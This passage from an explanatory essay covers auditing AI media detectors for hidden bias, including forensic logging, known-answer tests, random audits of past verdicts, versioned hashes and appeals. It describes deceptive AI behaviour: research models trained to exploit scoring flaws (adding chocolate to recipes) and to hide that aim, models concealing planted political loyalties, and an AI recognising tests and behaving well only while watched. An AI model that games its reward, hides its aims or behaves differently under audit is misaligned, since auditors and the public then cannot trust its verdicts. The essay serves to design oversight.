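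Identifying the culprit requires evidence from inside the company, such as access records, earlier versions of the model and the instructions it received. This evidence can mislead, because an AI system might work through an employee's account, or an employee might tell the AI to make the change. Whoever controls the server may also control its logs, and Fox-IT's investigation of DigiNotar concluded that a lack of suspicious entries proved nothing. Its best clue to the intruder's location came when the intruder once connected without the usual disguise, a mistake corrected within seconds. Companies can't count on such mistakes, but they can give each AI system its own account and copy every log entry to a machine that the system can't reach.

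Investigators could then run a copy of the AI system with its instructions removed. If the skew disappears, the instructions probably caused it, and the next step is to find out who wrote them. If the skew remains, the cause is probably in the trained model, but this test doesn't show whether somebody planted it or it arose by accident.

Looking for an aim inside a model is difficult but not hopeless. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a language model to exploit flaws in the automated scoring used to train it. For instance, it added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, because it had learned that the scoring rewarded chocolate. The researchers also trained the model not to reveal this aim, then gave it to four teams who didn't know what the aim was.

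Three of the four teams found the model's hidden aim. They had access to its internal workings and training data, and their methods included searching the data, provoking the model into odd behaviour, and using a tool that breaks its internal activity into recognisable patterns. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the aim. An outsider testing a proprietary detector is in roughly the same position, although one team's failure is thin evidence. The teams also knew they were taking part in an exercise, while a bank's auditor would have no particular reason to suspect a hidden aim.

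Later work has tried to automate these audits. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) reports that an AI investigator identified the same model's aim in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many investigations. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models with planted behaviours, including secret political loyalties, that they don't disclose when asked, and reports that auditing is harder when the models have had more training against disclosing them. These results concern language models that answer in words. An auditor can't question a small detector that returns only a score, and would have to depend more on the detector's training data and pattern of errors.

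### Safeguards

The most useful safeguard is a known-answer test, in which someone submits files whose origin is already known. DigiNotar's routine comparison of records was a test of this kind, and it exposed the breach as soon as it was working again. The Symantec case shows that a test can miss a problem when it covers the wrong months or leaves out part of the business. Known-answer tests of a detector should therefore run all year, concentrate on the clips with the most at stake, and be controlled by someone other than the operator.

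A capable AI system might also recognise a test and behave well until it was over. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this without AI, using software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution only then. Researchers noticed the difference when they measured exhaust on ordinary roads. A batch of 1,140 clips from an auditor's account, some from a well-known archive, would be about as easy to recognise. Auditors can make a test harder to recognise by filming new clips and submitting them a few at a time from ordinary accounts.

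A better answer is to audit old verdicts. A year after an election, an auditor could pick clips at random from the service's records, trace their origins and see which verdicts were wrong. Nobody running the service could have known in advance which clips would be picked, so the service would have had to judge all of them fairly to be sure of passing. The operator would need to keep the files, or at least their hashes, and a tamper-proof record of the verdicts. The audit would come too late to protect that election, and some clips would be impossible to trace, but the prospect of it might deter an owner who cares about being caught.

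Versioned thresholds make it possible to check past verdicts. The operator gives every setting a number and records who changed it, when and why. It could also publish a daily hash of the model and its settings, so that an auditor could later confirm that the version under test was the one in use. The hash would reveal nothing useful to an attacker. This would catch a secret change to the threshold, but not a bias the model acquired in training. Requiring a second person to approve changes would help only if that person could refuse them, since managers can override warnings that work, as they did at CrossCert.

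Comparing rival validators is a strong check on signatures, because validators that apply the same rules should give the same answer. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* points out that C2PA's conformance program sets no security requirements for validators. The paper recommends independent security audits of certified products. A shared set of test files with agreed answers would also help, because outsiders could then tell an odd result from a difference in the rules. Comparing rival detectors is a weaker check because they often share weaknesses, so it is most useful for choosing which clips to trace.

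Keeping the original file can settle a single case without statistics, for example when a platform wrongly reports a signature as invalid. It also helps against an attack Nemecek and colleagues mention, in which someone strips a file's manifest and attaches a new one with altered statements. If a video is unsigned, a witness who kept the original can at least give the detector and a human examiner a copy that no messaging app has compressed. But people who film police or soldiers often have good reason to delete the original, and a phone can be lost or seized.

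Appeals bring in the people most likely to know that a verdict is wrong. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* argues that provenance works best when people can inspect and challenge its claims instead of just seeing a badge, and the same is true of a detector's score. A person with access to the original file should decide the appeal, because an appeal decided by the same AI system is worth little.

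Appeals are a poor way to measure bias, however. If a service wrongly flags 40 of 1,000 genuine clips and 5% of their owners appeal, it will receive only two appeals. A well-organised party will also appeal more than a group of frightened witnesses, so the side with more successful appeals may not be the side the service treats worse. The operator could correct for this by choosing some flagged clips at random and reviewing them as if their owners had appealed.
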